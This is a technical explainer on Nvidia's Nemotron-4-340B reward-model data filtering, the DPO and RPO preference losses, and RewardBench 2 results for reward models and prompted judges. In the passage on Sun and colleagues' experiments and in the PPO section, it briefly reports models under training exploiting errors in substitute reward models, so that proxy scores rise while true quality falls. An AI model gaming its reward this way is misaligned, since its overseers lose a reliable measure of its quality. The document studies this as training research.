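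### From a topic to a prompt

Nvidia began by generating prompts, which gave it control over the mix of tasks and topics. It asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a list of broad topics and then for subtopics of each. Topics collected by hand brought the total to about 3,000. For bread, a subtopic of food and drink, Mixtral might write the question "Why does sourdough rise?" These questions were usually very short, so Nvidia had the model rewrite them with more detail, perhaps as "My sourdough comes out dense although the starter looks active. Why does sourdough rise, and what could be going wrong?"

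Similar steps produced writing tasks, questions about a given web document, and math and Python problems. The math problems came from a list of about 17,000 keywords, and the Python problems from a list of about 12,000. Nvidia extended some prompts with an instruction that a program can check, such as "Your response should have three paragraphs."

Nvidia also mixed in real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. It had Mixtral answer both real and synthetic prompts, then had the reward model rate the answers for helpfulness. Answers to the real prompts got lower ratings on average, so Nvidia concluded that real prompts are harder. Comparing ratings across prompts in this way relies on the fixed scale of a regression reward model.

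Nvidia split the prompts into two non-overlapping sets, one for supervised fine-tuning and one for preference data. It removed LMSYS prompts flagged as potentially unsafe from the supervised set but kept them in the preference set so that the model could learn to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

### Dropping weak dialogues

If the sourdough prompt is in the supervised set, it becomes the opening of a three-turn dialogue in which one model writes both sides. For the user's turns, the model's instructions describe a kind of person, such as someone critical who writes concisely. A later step removes pleasantries such as "Thank you for" to make the messages more like those of real users. The reward model then scores the dialogue, and Nvidia discards it if the score is below a threshold.

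With a threshold of 3.5, for example, the filter would keep a dialogue scoring 4.2 and remove one scoring 3.1. Nvidia has not disclosed the threshold it used, whether it applied to helpfulness alone or to a weighted sum of the five attributes, or how many dialogues it removed. Another team could therefore copy the method but would have to find its own threshold by reading dialogues that score near possible cutoffs.

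Nvidia's comparison of prompts also makes it likely that a single threshold would tilt the dataset towards easy prompts. If answers to real requests score lower on average, the filter will discard more of them, including some where the prompt is valuable and only the answer is weak. A developer could avoid this by generating several answers to each hard prompt and keeping the best, or by setting separate thresholds for different sources. Nvidia doesn't say whether it did either.

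Supervised fine-tuning had two stages, the first with about 800,000 synthetic coding examples and the second with 200,000 general ones. Nvidia had a language model assess each coding problem and its solution, so a prompted judge screened most of the supervised examples. HelpSteer2 contains no coding prompts, which may be why Nvidia didn't use the reward model for this, although that model did well on the code in RewardBench.

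### Ranking responses to the same prompt

If the sourdough prompt goes into the preference set instead, several models answer it. Nvidia picked these models at random from the intermediate versions of its chat model so the responses would vary. To make harder examples, it also sampled several responses from its best model at the time, since these tend to be closer in quality. The pipeline then has to determine which response is better.

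Nvidia used known answers or programs to judge responses where it could. The prompts included problems from the training sets of GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics), which come with answers. Nvidia labeled responses that reached the right answer as chosen and the others as rejected. A short Python program checks an instruction such as "Your response should have three paragraphs" by counting the paragraphs.

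These checks make very few mistakes about the property they test. The reward model, by contrast, scored 93.7% on RewardBench's Reasoning category, so it chose wrongly in about one of every 16 pairs. Its mistakes are also unlikely to be random. A judge trained on general ratings might overrate a fluent solution with an arithmetic slip, and a model trained on such labels would learn to write more solutions like it.

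However, a program checks only what it was written to check. If it checks for three paragraphs, it marks a dull three-paragraph answer about sourdough as chosen over an excellent one with four. Nvidia used the reward model to screen the quality of chosen responses only where no ground truth was available, so by this description nothing would have removed the dull answer later.

Most prompts have no such check, so Nvidia ranked the responses to them by reward-model score. If three answers to the sourdough question score 4.2, 3.9 and 1.0, the answer with 4.2 can be the chosen response in a pair with either of the others.

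### Keeping only pairs with a good chosen response

The ranking doesn't measure whether the chosen response is good, so two bad answers with scores of 1.0 and 0.4 still make a valid pair. This matters less in ordinary DPO, where the model learns only from the difference between the two responses, but Nvidia changed the loss in a way that made the chosen response's quality matter more.

The change was meant to address a known weakness of DPO. If training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and that of the rejected response by 15, the gap between them widens by 10. The DPO loss then falls just as much as if the chosen response's log-probability had risen by 10 and the rejected one's had stayed the same. Nvidia consistently saw both responses become less likely as the gap grew, even when the chosen one was very good. Longer training also led to overfitting, and gains on one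 benchmark usually came with losses on another.

Nvidia therefore added a term that rewards the model for imitating the chosen response:

loss = DPO loss − λ log π(chosen)

Here π(chosen) is the probability that the model assigns to the chosen response, and λ is a weight that Nvidia tuned between 0.00001 and 0.001. This term trains the model to write the chosen response even when both responses in a pair are bad. Nvidia therefore used the reward model again to keep only pairs whose chosen response scored well. This left 160,000 examples for DPO, or 625 updates per pass at a batch size of 256.

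For the next stage, Nvidia loosened this filter and used 300,000 examples. It also set λ to 0.00001, the bottom of the earlier range. A looser filter suits a small λ because the quality of the chosen response matters less when training puts less weight on imitating it.

### Why Nvidia replaced its prompted judge

For early versions of the preference data, Nvidia prompted a language model to compare two responses. It instructed the model to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, and to disregard length. The model was to explain its comparison briefly, then name the better response or declare a tie. Nvidia ran each comparison with the responses in both orders and kept the pair only if the two verdicts agreed.

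Nvidia later switched from the prompted judge to the reward model because the reward model was more accurate on RewardBench's Chat Hard category. On its 456 prompts, the reward model had an accuracy of 0.87 and the judge 0.54. The judge therefore chose correctly about 246 times, compared with the 228 expected from guessing.

The figure is weak evidence about prompted judges in general. Nvidia's report doesn't name the model behind it. A reasonable guess is Mixtral or one of Nvidia's own intermediate models, since these generated the data and Nvidia took care to use permissively licensed models. The report's RewardBench table also includes several prompted judges that did much better.

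| Judge | Type | Chat Hard accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Reward model | 87.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 80.6 |
| GPT-4, April 2024 version | Prompted judge | 75.4 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | Prompted judge | 74.3 |
| Cohere, May 2024 | Reward model | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 70.4 |
| Cohere, March 2024 | Reward model | 65.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Prompted judge | 60.3 |
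| Nvidia's earlier judge | Prompted judge, model not named | 54 |

Every named prompted judge in Nvidia's table beat the one Nvidia had been using. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 27 points higher than the old judge, and the reward model scored 33 points higher. Gemini also beat both of Cohere's reward models by more than 9 points, so training a model specifically to judge did not guarantee a better result on these pairs. The comparison therefore supports only the choice of Nvidia's reward model over its old judge. Nvidia may have been unable in practice to use Gemini or GPT-4, given the usual restrictions on training competing models with their outputs. In that case, the old judge's score of 0.54 was the relevant baseline for its decision.

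The benchmark may also understate the quality of the prompted judge's labels, because Nvidia discarded the pairs on which the judge's verdict changed when the two responses were swapped. Suppose a judge always picks the first response on half of all pairs and is right 80% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy averaged over both orders is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65%, but once the pairs it decides by position are discarded, 80% of the remaining labels are correct. This filtering removes half the data, most likely including many of the close pairs from which a good model has most to learn. The reward model, by contrast, labels every pair whose scores differ.

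The benchmark can't show which judge's labels would have trained the better chat model. To find out, Nvidia would have had to label the same responses with both judges and train a model on each set. Its successive datasets don't test this, because the generator and the base model also changed. Nvidia used data generated by Mixtral to train an early version of the 340B model, which then generated data for the next version. Each new model surpassed the one that had generated its training data, which Nvidia attributes to stronger base models as well as better data. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, discussed in a later section, includes a direct test of two annotators.

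### Reward-aware Preference Optimization

DPO uses only the order of the two responses. It treats a pair with scores of 4.2 and 3.9 just like one with scores of 4.2 and 1.0, although the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one in the first pair and poor in the second. DPO training keeps widening the gap between the responses, so the model also unlearns good responses that ranked second. Nvidia designed Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) to avoid this by giving each pair its own target gap.

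The derivation starts from the quantity inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss, the implicit gap between the two responses:

a = β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

The reward model supplies the target gap,

b = η (r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is its score and η a scaling factor, which Nvidia set to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of a corresponds to a probability of σ(a) that an annotator prefers the chosen response, and a gap of b to a probability of σ(b). RPO compares the two probabilities using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

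RPO loss = σ(b) log(σ(b)/σ(a)) + (1 − σ(b)) log((1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(a)))

The loss is zero when the gap a equals the target b and positive otherwise. Its derivative with respect to a is σ(a) − σ(b), so training widens the gap when it is smaller than the target and narrows it when it is larger. The corresponding derivative for DPO is σ(a) − 1, which is always negative, so widening the gap always lowers the DPO loss. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO is the special case of RPO with an infinite target gap.

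With η = 1, the targets for the two sourdough pairs are 0.3 and 3.2. The table gives the size of the derivative at several values of the implicit gap, and whether training raises or lowers the gap at each one. The gap is zero at the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical.

| Implicit gap | DPO, either pair | RPO, scores 4.2 and 3.9 | RPO, scores 4.2 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
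| 0 | 0.50, wider | 0.07, wider | 0.46, wider |
| 0.3 | 0.43, wider | 0 | 0.39, wider |
| 3.2 | 0.04, wider | 0.39, narrower | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01, wider | 0.42, narrower | 0.03, narrower |

RPO and DPO start with almost the same update for the lopsided pair. For the close pair, RPO's initial update is one-seventh the size of DPO's, and RPO stops widening the gap between the two responses while it is still small.

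How much the model has to change to reach a target depends on β. With β = 0.1, a target of 0.3 means that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of e³, or about 20, from its starting value. For a target of 3.2, the factor is e³², or about 80 trillion. If the two responses total 400 tokens, this amounts to changing each token's probability by about 8%.

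RPO needs more from a judge than DPO does because its target depends on the size of the difference between two scores. A reward model provides that difference, but a prompted judge that only names the better response doesn't. This is a reason to use a reward model as the annotator, independent of its accuracy on RewardBench.

The scores must also be on a suitable scale. With η = 1, a gap of 0.3 implies that 57% of annotators would prefer the chosen response, and a gap of 3.2 implies 96%. Training a regression reward model doesn't ensure that these percentages are right, because the model learns to predict ratings, not the outcomes of comparisons. η multiplies the gap, so at η = 10 the close pair has a target of 3, and RPO treats it much as DPO would. Sun and colleagues tuned η between 1 and 100 in their experiments.

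Nvidia's formula takes both scores from the reward model, which creates another problem for pairs labelled by a program. If the response that passed the program's check scores lower than the one that failed, the target is negative, and training would favour the wrong response. Nvidia doesn't explain how it handled such pairs.

### What the results of each stage can show

Nvidia tested the model after each stage of training. It ran RPO three times, with each round using the previous round's model as both its starting point and its reference. MT-Bench tests conversation, with GPT-4 Turbo grading the answers out of 10. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests Python programming. The IFEval score is the percentage of prompts on which the model follows every checkable instruction.

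| Test | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

DPO had little effect on the scores. The first round of RPO raised every score, including IFEval, which rose from 61.7 to 78.2. Nvidia describes the gains from RPO as uniform. That is true of the first round and of the three rounds combined, but HumanEval fell by 2.4 points in the second round and MT-Bench fell slightly in the third.

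The move from DPO to RPO changed several things at once, so the table doesn't show how much the new loss, or the reward model whose scores it uses, contributed. RPO used a different loss, a dataset nearly twice as large, a looser filter on chosen responses and a lower weight on imitating them, and the model had also trained for longer. The reward model helped select the data for both stages, and Nvidia trained no version with a different judge for comparison.

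The gain on IFEval, the largest in the table, is particularly hard to attribute to the reward model. Nvidia took its checkable instructions from the templates in the paper that introduced IFEval, and a program, which is a better judge of this skill than the reward model, decided which responses had followed them. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of GSM8K, whose training problems came with known answers.

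Sun and colleagues at Nvidia later compared the losses under controlled conditions. They treated Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's scores as the true measure of quality, so the experiment tested only how well each method optimises for a given judge. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 responses from Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. Each model then generated several responses to each of 120,000 LMSYS prompts, and the reward model scored them. For each prompt, the researchers used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a random response as the rejected one. After training, they counted how often the reward model scored the new model's answer above the starting model's on 1,024 held-out prompts.

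With the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO won on 70.5% of prompts and RPO on 69.1%, a difference within the margin of error. With the 70-billion-parameter model, trained only once per method, DPO led by 81.7% to 78.7%. Once both methods were well tuned, using the size of the score gap brought no clear benefit. The choice of distance did matter, since a version of RPO that uses the squared difference between the gaps, instead of comparing the probabilities they imply, won on only 63.3% and 72.1% of prompts, respectively.

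Repeating the process helped much more. In each new round, the researchers generated responses from the latest model, largely to new prompts, and updated the reference model. Over three rounds of RPO, the larger model's win rate rose from 75.9% to 85.2% and then 90.3%. Over three rounds of DPO, the smaller model's win rate rose from 68.0% to 83.0%. This suggests that the improvement after DPO in 2024 came more from the additional training and data than from the new loss. The evidence is indirect, however. The researchers did not measure IFEval scores or examine Nvidia's main complaint about DPO, that improving results on one benchmark worsened them on others.

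Sun and colleagues trained new reward models on the preference pairs that the 340B model had labelled, then used these copies as the reward in further training. The win rate with RPO reached only 57.3% for the small model and 52.9% for the large one, far below what training on the pairs directly had achieved. During training, the scores from the copies kept rising while those from the original fell, because the models being trained were exploiting errors in the copies. When the original reward model supplied the scores instead, the win rates were 78.6% and 85.7%. A developer who has the weights of a strong reward model can use it this way, but someone who has only the dataset it labelled may do better with DPO than by training a substitute.

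All these win rates come from the same reward model that guided the training, so they do not show that people would prefer the responses. Nvidia also asked trained annotators to compare the 2024 chat model's responses with those of a GPT-4 model from November 2023 on 136 prompts. Nemotron won 28.2% of the comparisons, tied 46.6% and lost 25.2%, effectively a draw on a sample this small. The annotators judged 20.1% of its responses too long, compared with 25.7% of GPT-4's. The reward model's negative weight on verbosity may have helped, but confirming this would require a comparison with a model trained without that filter.

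### Reward-model filtering in Nvidia's tools in 2026

NeMo Curator, Nvidia's open-source toolkit for preparing training data, offers the same method. *Reward Models*, a page in its documentation for the February 2026 release, recommends the 340B model for a comprehensive assessment of conversations and a smaller 34-billion-parameter model for basic filtering. The developer sends a conversation to the model and receives a rating for each attribute. In the page's example, a user asks what to see in Paris, and the assistant's answer gets 1.62 for helpfulness, 1.65 for correctness, 3.31 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and 0.52 for verbosity. The weighted sum of these ratings, using the weights from the model card, is about 3.3.

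The developer still has to turn the ratings into a filter. Requiring a helpfulness of at least 2 would drop the Paris answer, while requiring a weighted sum of at least 3 would keep it. The page also misleadingly describes verbosity as "appropriate length and detail level", which suggests that a higher rating is better. In HelpSteer2, a higher rating only means a longer-winded response, so setting a minimum verbosity would filter out concise answers.

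The sample code calls a service hosted by Nvidia, so users lose the reproducibility of downloaded weights. It is also unclear how well the feature fits the current toolkit, which now runs on the Ray framework. In the *NeMo Curator Release Notes* for the February release, Nvidia lists finishing the move of synthetic data generation to Ray as future work.

Nvidia's newer additions rely on prompted judges. *Release Notes for NeMo Curator 26.09* (September 2026) introduces a workflow in which the developer writes the judge's instructions, a scoring rubric and the filter rules in configuration files, and a language model on a local server scores the whole dataset. The release notes don't mention reward models. In *Frontier Judge QA Filter* (2026), a sample script for another Nvidia tool, a large model that can read images scores synthetic questions and answers about long documents against five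 rubrics, including ones for question quality and answer correctness.

The 340B reward model could not do that job because it reads only text, can't fit a long document in its context and always rates the same five attributes. A developer can give a prompted judge a new criterion by editing its instructions, but this flexibility doesn't make its scores accurate. In Nvidia's tutorial *Evaluate Response Quality with LLM-as-a-Judge*, a prompted judge rates the five HelpSteer2 attributes from 0 to 4. Developers then compare the ratings with human annotations and revise the instructions until the two agree better. A team that filters with the reward model needs the same comparison to choose its threshold, but if the ratings are wrong for its data, the team has to retrain the model or find another judge.

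## RewardBench 2: reward models and prompted judges on the same test

Nvidia dropped its prompted judge because of its results on 456 pairs, and never named the model behind it. A fairer comparison would test many reward models and prompted judges on the same prompts. RewardBench 2 comes closer to this. Researchers led by the Allen Institute for AI released it in 2025 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2026. Malik and colleagues scored over 100 judges on it, then used some of the reward models to select responses and to train a language model, so their results bear on usefulness as well as accuracy.

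### One correct response among four

In the first RewardBench, a judge chose between two responses. Most prompts in RewardBench 2 have four responses, only one of which is correct, and the judge gets credit only if it ranks that one first. Random guessing would score 25% on these prompts.

This format lowers scores even if the material is no harder. Suppose a judge scores the correct response above any single incorrect one 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will score the correct response above all three incorrect ones on 0.9³, or about 73%, of prompts. In practice, a judge that misreads a prompt will often make several mistakes on it, so the effect is smaller. But the format probably still explains some of the 20-point drop from the first benchmark to the second.

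About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished requests that users of WildChat, a free chatbot service, agreed to share. Most earlier benchmarks for reward models took their prompts from tests that developers also use on finished chat models. If a judge's benchmark score then correlates with a chat model's test score, the shared prompts may be the reason. RewardBench 2 compares its prompts with those in twenty widely used tests and finds no overlap.

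| Domain | Prompts | The correct response | How the team established this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains no factual errors | Two language models judged each response, and the team used only labels on which they agreed |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checked the constraint, and people checked that obeying it had not spoiled the response |
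| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the right answer | Majority vote among models' answers, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses a request that a model should refuse | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then people checked every item |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question in the prompt | The incorrect responses answer altered versions of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers | The team wrote the items with help from models and checked them by hand |

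The wrong responses include both natural and deliberate mistakes. For Factuality, the team told some models to insert subtle errors. One rejected answer about cricket explains a "bat-smacking bonus" that does not exist. In Focus, the rejected responses can be accurate and well written. One prompt asks for reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the rejected responses instead discuss the bombings' environmental effects, their influence on later diplomacy and the shift in American public opinion.

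Every Safety item has one refusal and three responses that comply. A judge that always preferred refusals would therefore do very well, but it would lose points on the first RewardBench, which also had harmless requests that a model should answer. The team left out some contested categories, such as subjective questions, but some items still depend on value judgements. For example, refusing to explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun counts as correct, and some developers would disagree.

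### Why a Ties score is not an accuracy

A typical Ties prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow." A good judge scores every valid colour above every invalid one without strongly preferring red to green. The Ties score combines these two requirements.

Suppose a reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.6, blue 2.2 and brown 1.5. It meets the first requirement because all three valid colours beat brown. The second requires the gap between valid and invalid answers to exceed the gap between the best and worst valid ones. Blue is 0.7 ahead of brown, but red is 0.8 ahead of blue, so the reward model fails. In reinforcement learning, scores like these would reward the model being trained more for switching from blue to red than from brown to blue, and its answers would become less varied for no benefit.

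The Ties score is a composite, so a score of 81 does not mean that the judge was right on 81% of the prompts. The overall score is the unweighted average of the Ties score and five accuracies.

### Two ways of prompting a judge

Unlike a scalar reward model, a prompted judge needs instructions, and Malik and colleagues tried two approaches. In one, the judge received all four responses and picked the best. In the other, it rated each response separately from 1 to 10, and the researchers treated the ratings as rewards. If the correct response tied for the top rating, the judge scored half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie, and a quarter for a four-way tie. A judge that rated every response 7 would therefore score 25%.

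RewardBench 2 reports whichever approach gave each prompted judge the better result, because there is no agreed best way to prompt a judge. This probably makes the comparison fairer overall, but two prompted judges in the same table may have done different tasks. Taking the higher of two results also slightly inflates the prompted judges' scores, since reward models had only one attempt. However, commercial providers' filters may have blocked some of the Safety requests, which would lower the scores of the judges they host.

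### The results by domain

In the 2025 launch results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77.2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, an open-weight reward model with 70 billion parameters, both scored 76.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. If we treat the prompts as a random sample, each of these averages has a standard error of a little over one point, so Gemini, Claude and INF-ORM are effectively tied.

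The domain scores differ much more. The table below gives the figures from the 2026 publication, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 77.7. The last row is recalculated to count every prompt equally.

| Domain | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.1 | 82.7 | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 41.9 | 41.9 | 57.5 | 61.9 |
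| Mathematics | 69.9 | 74.9 | 85.2 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.4 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 90.3 | 86.2 | 84.1 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 86.2 | 83.7 | 80.9 | 81.1 |
| Official average | 76.5 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 79.5 |
| Average weighted by prompts | 81.3 | 81.1 | 79.1 | 80.4 |

The Gemini models are well ahead on mathematics and precise instructions. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.3 on precise instructions and INF-ORM scored 41.9. Both domains suit a judge that can write, since it can solve the problem itself or search a response for the letter u, while a scalar reward model has to reach its score in a single pass. However, being able to write is not enough, because Claude Opus 4 did no better than INF-ORM on precise instructions.

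INF-ORM leads the other three on Safety and Focus. Reward models don't always have this advantage, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older prompted judge, scored 92.1 on Focus.

### How the weighting decides the order

The official average gives each domain a weight of one sixth, whatever its size. A precise-instructions prompt therefore counts about three times as much as a Focus prompt (495/160 ≈ 3.1). This helps Gemini, whose advantage lies in the two domains with relatively few prompts. If every prompt counts equally, the average for Gemini 2.5 Flash is

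(475 × 67.4 + 160 × 57.5 + 183 × 85.2 + 450 × 90.9 + 495 × 84.1 + 102 × 80.9) / 1,865 ≈ 79.1

and the same calculation for INF-ORM gives 81.3. The order of the two is now reversed. The launch scores lead to the same conclusion, with 78.9 for Gemini and 81.3 for INF-ORM. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, three points ahead in the official average, falls behind. (The Ties term is not a percentage of prompts, so this is only an approximate count of correct choices, but Ties makes up just 5% of the total.)

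Neither weighting is the right one, because the number of prompts in a domain depends partly on how many good items the team could construct, and equal weights assume that a developer cares as much about rainbow colours as about factual errors. Someone who filters mathematics lessons should look at the mathematics score and would clearly prefer Gemini to INF-ORM, while someone who screens general chat data for off-topic answers would prefer INF-ORM.

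### Whether language-model labels favour prompted judges

Language models helped label Factuality and Safety, two large domains that make up half of the benchmark. This could give prompted judges an unfair advantage, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as the labelling models is marked correct. The Factuality filter may also make the items easier for prompted judges, since it removes responses on which two language models disagreed.

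The results show no sign of a large advantage. Prompted judges do best on precise instructions and mathematics, where programs and manual checks determined the labels. They trail INF-ORM by at least five points on Safety. On Factuality, Claude Opus 4 scores higher than INF-ORM and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores lower. People checked every Safety item by hand but only spot-checked Factuality, so any bias is more likely to remain in Factuality.

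Reward models might benefit from such labels too, because many of them learn from language models' judgements. The team trained reward models on two collections of preference pairs: the Tulu mix, about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mix, about 80,000 pairs chosen from existing datasets. For each of the five smaller base models, training on the Tulu mix gave a Factuality score 8 to 13 points higher than training on the Skywork mix. The Tulu mix may contain more examples of factual errors, and it may also have taught the reward models to agree with GPT-4o. The scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

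A judge could also favour responses written by its own family of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote some of the responses, but no Gemini model contributed any to the five main domains, so this bias cannot explain Gemini's strong results there.

### The standings in 2026

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight reward model, has the highest score in the 2026 publication, at 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the general models, scores 79.5. When every prompt counts equally, the scores are 88.7 and 80.4. Skywork also scores higher on precise instructions, 66.3 to 61.9, although the standard error on 160 prompts is nearly four points. Gemini scores 12 points higher on mathematics.

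Two versions of Contextual AI's LMUnit rank between them, with scores of 82.1 and 80.5. Malik and colleagues label both versions "LM-as-a-judge", as they do Gemini and Claude. That label covers any model that judges by generating text, whether or not it was trained to judge, so these two scores are poor evidence of how well prompting alone works.

All these judges evaluated the same prompts and responses, but the Gemini and Claude models in the table date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times. Newer general models are often better judges. On the Chinese legal pairs of Huang and colleagues, accuracy rose from 79.0% with GPT-4.1 to 80.5% with GPT-5.2 and 83.7% with GPT-5.5. Current frontier models would therefore probably score higher on RewardBench 2 than those in its 2026 table, but it is hard to guess how much higher from a different benchmark.

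The legal results also show that the RewardBench 2 order doesn't hold on every benchmark. With the single prompt template that Huang and colleagues gave to all general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81.1% right, compared with 70.9% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The reward model therefore trailed by 10.2 points, although it led by 4.6 on RewardBench 2. The researchers think that preferences learned from general data transfer poorly to law. Language may also matter, since the Skywork model built on Qwen, a family from a Chinese company, did much better than the one built on Llama.

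A prompted judge's score also depends on its instructions. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent general model, on RewardBench 2 without its Ties subset. It scored 68.3 with plain instructions and 68.7 when it first wrote a list of criteria for each prompt. The same step lowered a small Qwen model's score from 57.0 to 50.6. The lists often left out what distinguished the responses, because the model wrote them before seeing any.

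The researchers then had DeepSeek write one reusable guide for each domain. They gave it trial judgements on 100 prompts from that domain, along with the correct answers, and had it draft several procedures for comparing responses. They kept the procedures that worked best on those prompts and had DeepSeek add more specific principles. On the remaining prompts, the guides raised the score to 86.8.

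That figure is not directly comparable with Skywork's 84.1, since it leaves out Ties and the 500 prompts used to write the guides. Only 60 precise-instructions prompts remained for testing. The Skywork model's official scores average 84.7 on the same five domains, but that average covers all the prompts. More importantly, DeepSeek's guides came from RewardBench 2's own labels, so they could include its conventions. The Safety score rose from 68.0 to 96.4, and much of that gain could come from a guide telling the judge to prefer refusals. Developers usually want a judge to follow their own conventions, and the result suggests that a few hundred labelled examples may be enough to write good instructions for one without training a model.

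### Choosing the best of 16 responses

To find out whether benchmark scores predict usefulness, Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models on best-of-N selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests covering mathematics, code, factual recall, general reasoning, chat and precise instruction-following. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and the researchers graded that response as if it were Tulu's only answer.

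The reward models' average scores on these seven tests correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Factuality was the best single predictor, which makes sense because factual errors spoil many kinds of answers. The mathematics domain predicted results on mathematics and code especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, since none of the tests measures those skills directly.

The choice of generator limits how far this result extends. The team also tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but so many of their 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model mattered little. Results on the different tests no longer correlated even with one another. The researchers reasonably concluded that a weaker generator gives a clearer measurement. But if a developer's model is already strong on the task, a reward model with a better RewardBench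 2 score may bring little practical gain.

The wide range of reward models also contributes to the high correlation. Predicting which of two judges will be more useful is easier when they score 40 and 75 than when they score 75 and 77.

### PPO and the lineage of the reward model

The team trained about 120 reward models to learn what raises a benchmark score. The starting model mattered a great deal. Trained on both preference mixes, the best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8, while the best one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68.2. Both starting models descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. This 4.6-point difference is larger than the gain from moving to the 70-billion-parameter Llama Instruct model, which scored 76.1. A second pass over the data also helped in some cases, contrary to the experience of OpenAI and Nvidia.

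Judging by the benchmark alone, a developer would choose the reward model built on Llama Instruct. The researchers tested that choice by using 17 of their reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, then averaging the results over nine tests. The model scored 54.1 before PPO, and a version trained with DPO on the Tulu preference data scored 60.3.

The table shows seven of the eight reward models trained with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for one pass over the data. It leaves out the eighth, which the team deliberately trained on flipped labels. The repeated rows are separate training runs. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

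| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
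| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The reward models built on Llama Instruct were better on the benchmark and at picking from 16 responses, but much worse for PPO. The one that scored highest on the benchmark, at 72.9, improved the model by only 0.4 points, while a reward model built on Tulu with the same data and settings improved it by 6.3. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the model being trained, meaning the same line of successive post-trained versions. Two reward models built on a later stage of that line, the final version of Tulu 3 8B, also worked, with PPO scores of 59.8 and 59.9.

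PPO results also suffered somewhat when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu mix, and the runs using the two reward models trained only on Skywork data scored 57.0 and 58.5.

The cause of the lineage effect is unclear. Misjudging Tulu's writing can't fully explain it, because the Llama-based reward models chose best among the 16 responses in the other experiment, which also came from Tulu 3 8B SFT. PPO, however, keeps changing the model in whatever direction raises the score, so the model may end up producing text unlike any of those 16 responses. A reward model of another lineage might have errors that are easier for PPO to exploit. Alternatively, the spread of the scores may matter, as earlier research on reward models in RLHF has suggested. The team repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from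 the starting model, and the gap remained.

Among the nine reward models with a matching lineage and matching prompts, RewardBench 2 scores hardly predicted PPO results. The scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, yet every PPO result fell between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The benchmark did identify very bad reward models. Three that the team trained on preference data with flipped labels scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1, and their PPO results were 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, respectively. The last result was far below the model's score before PPO.

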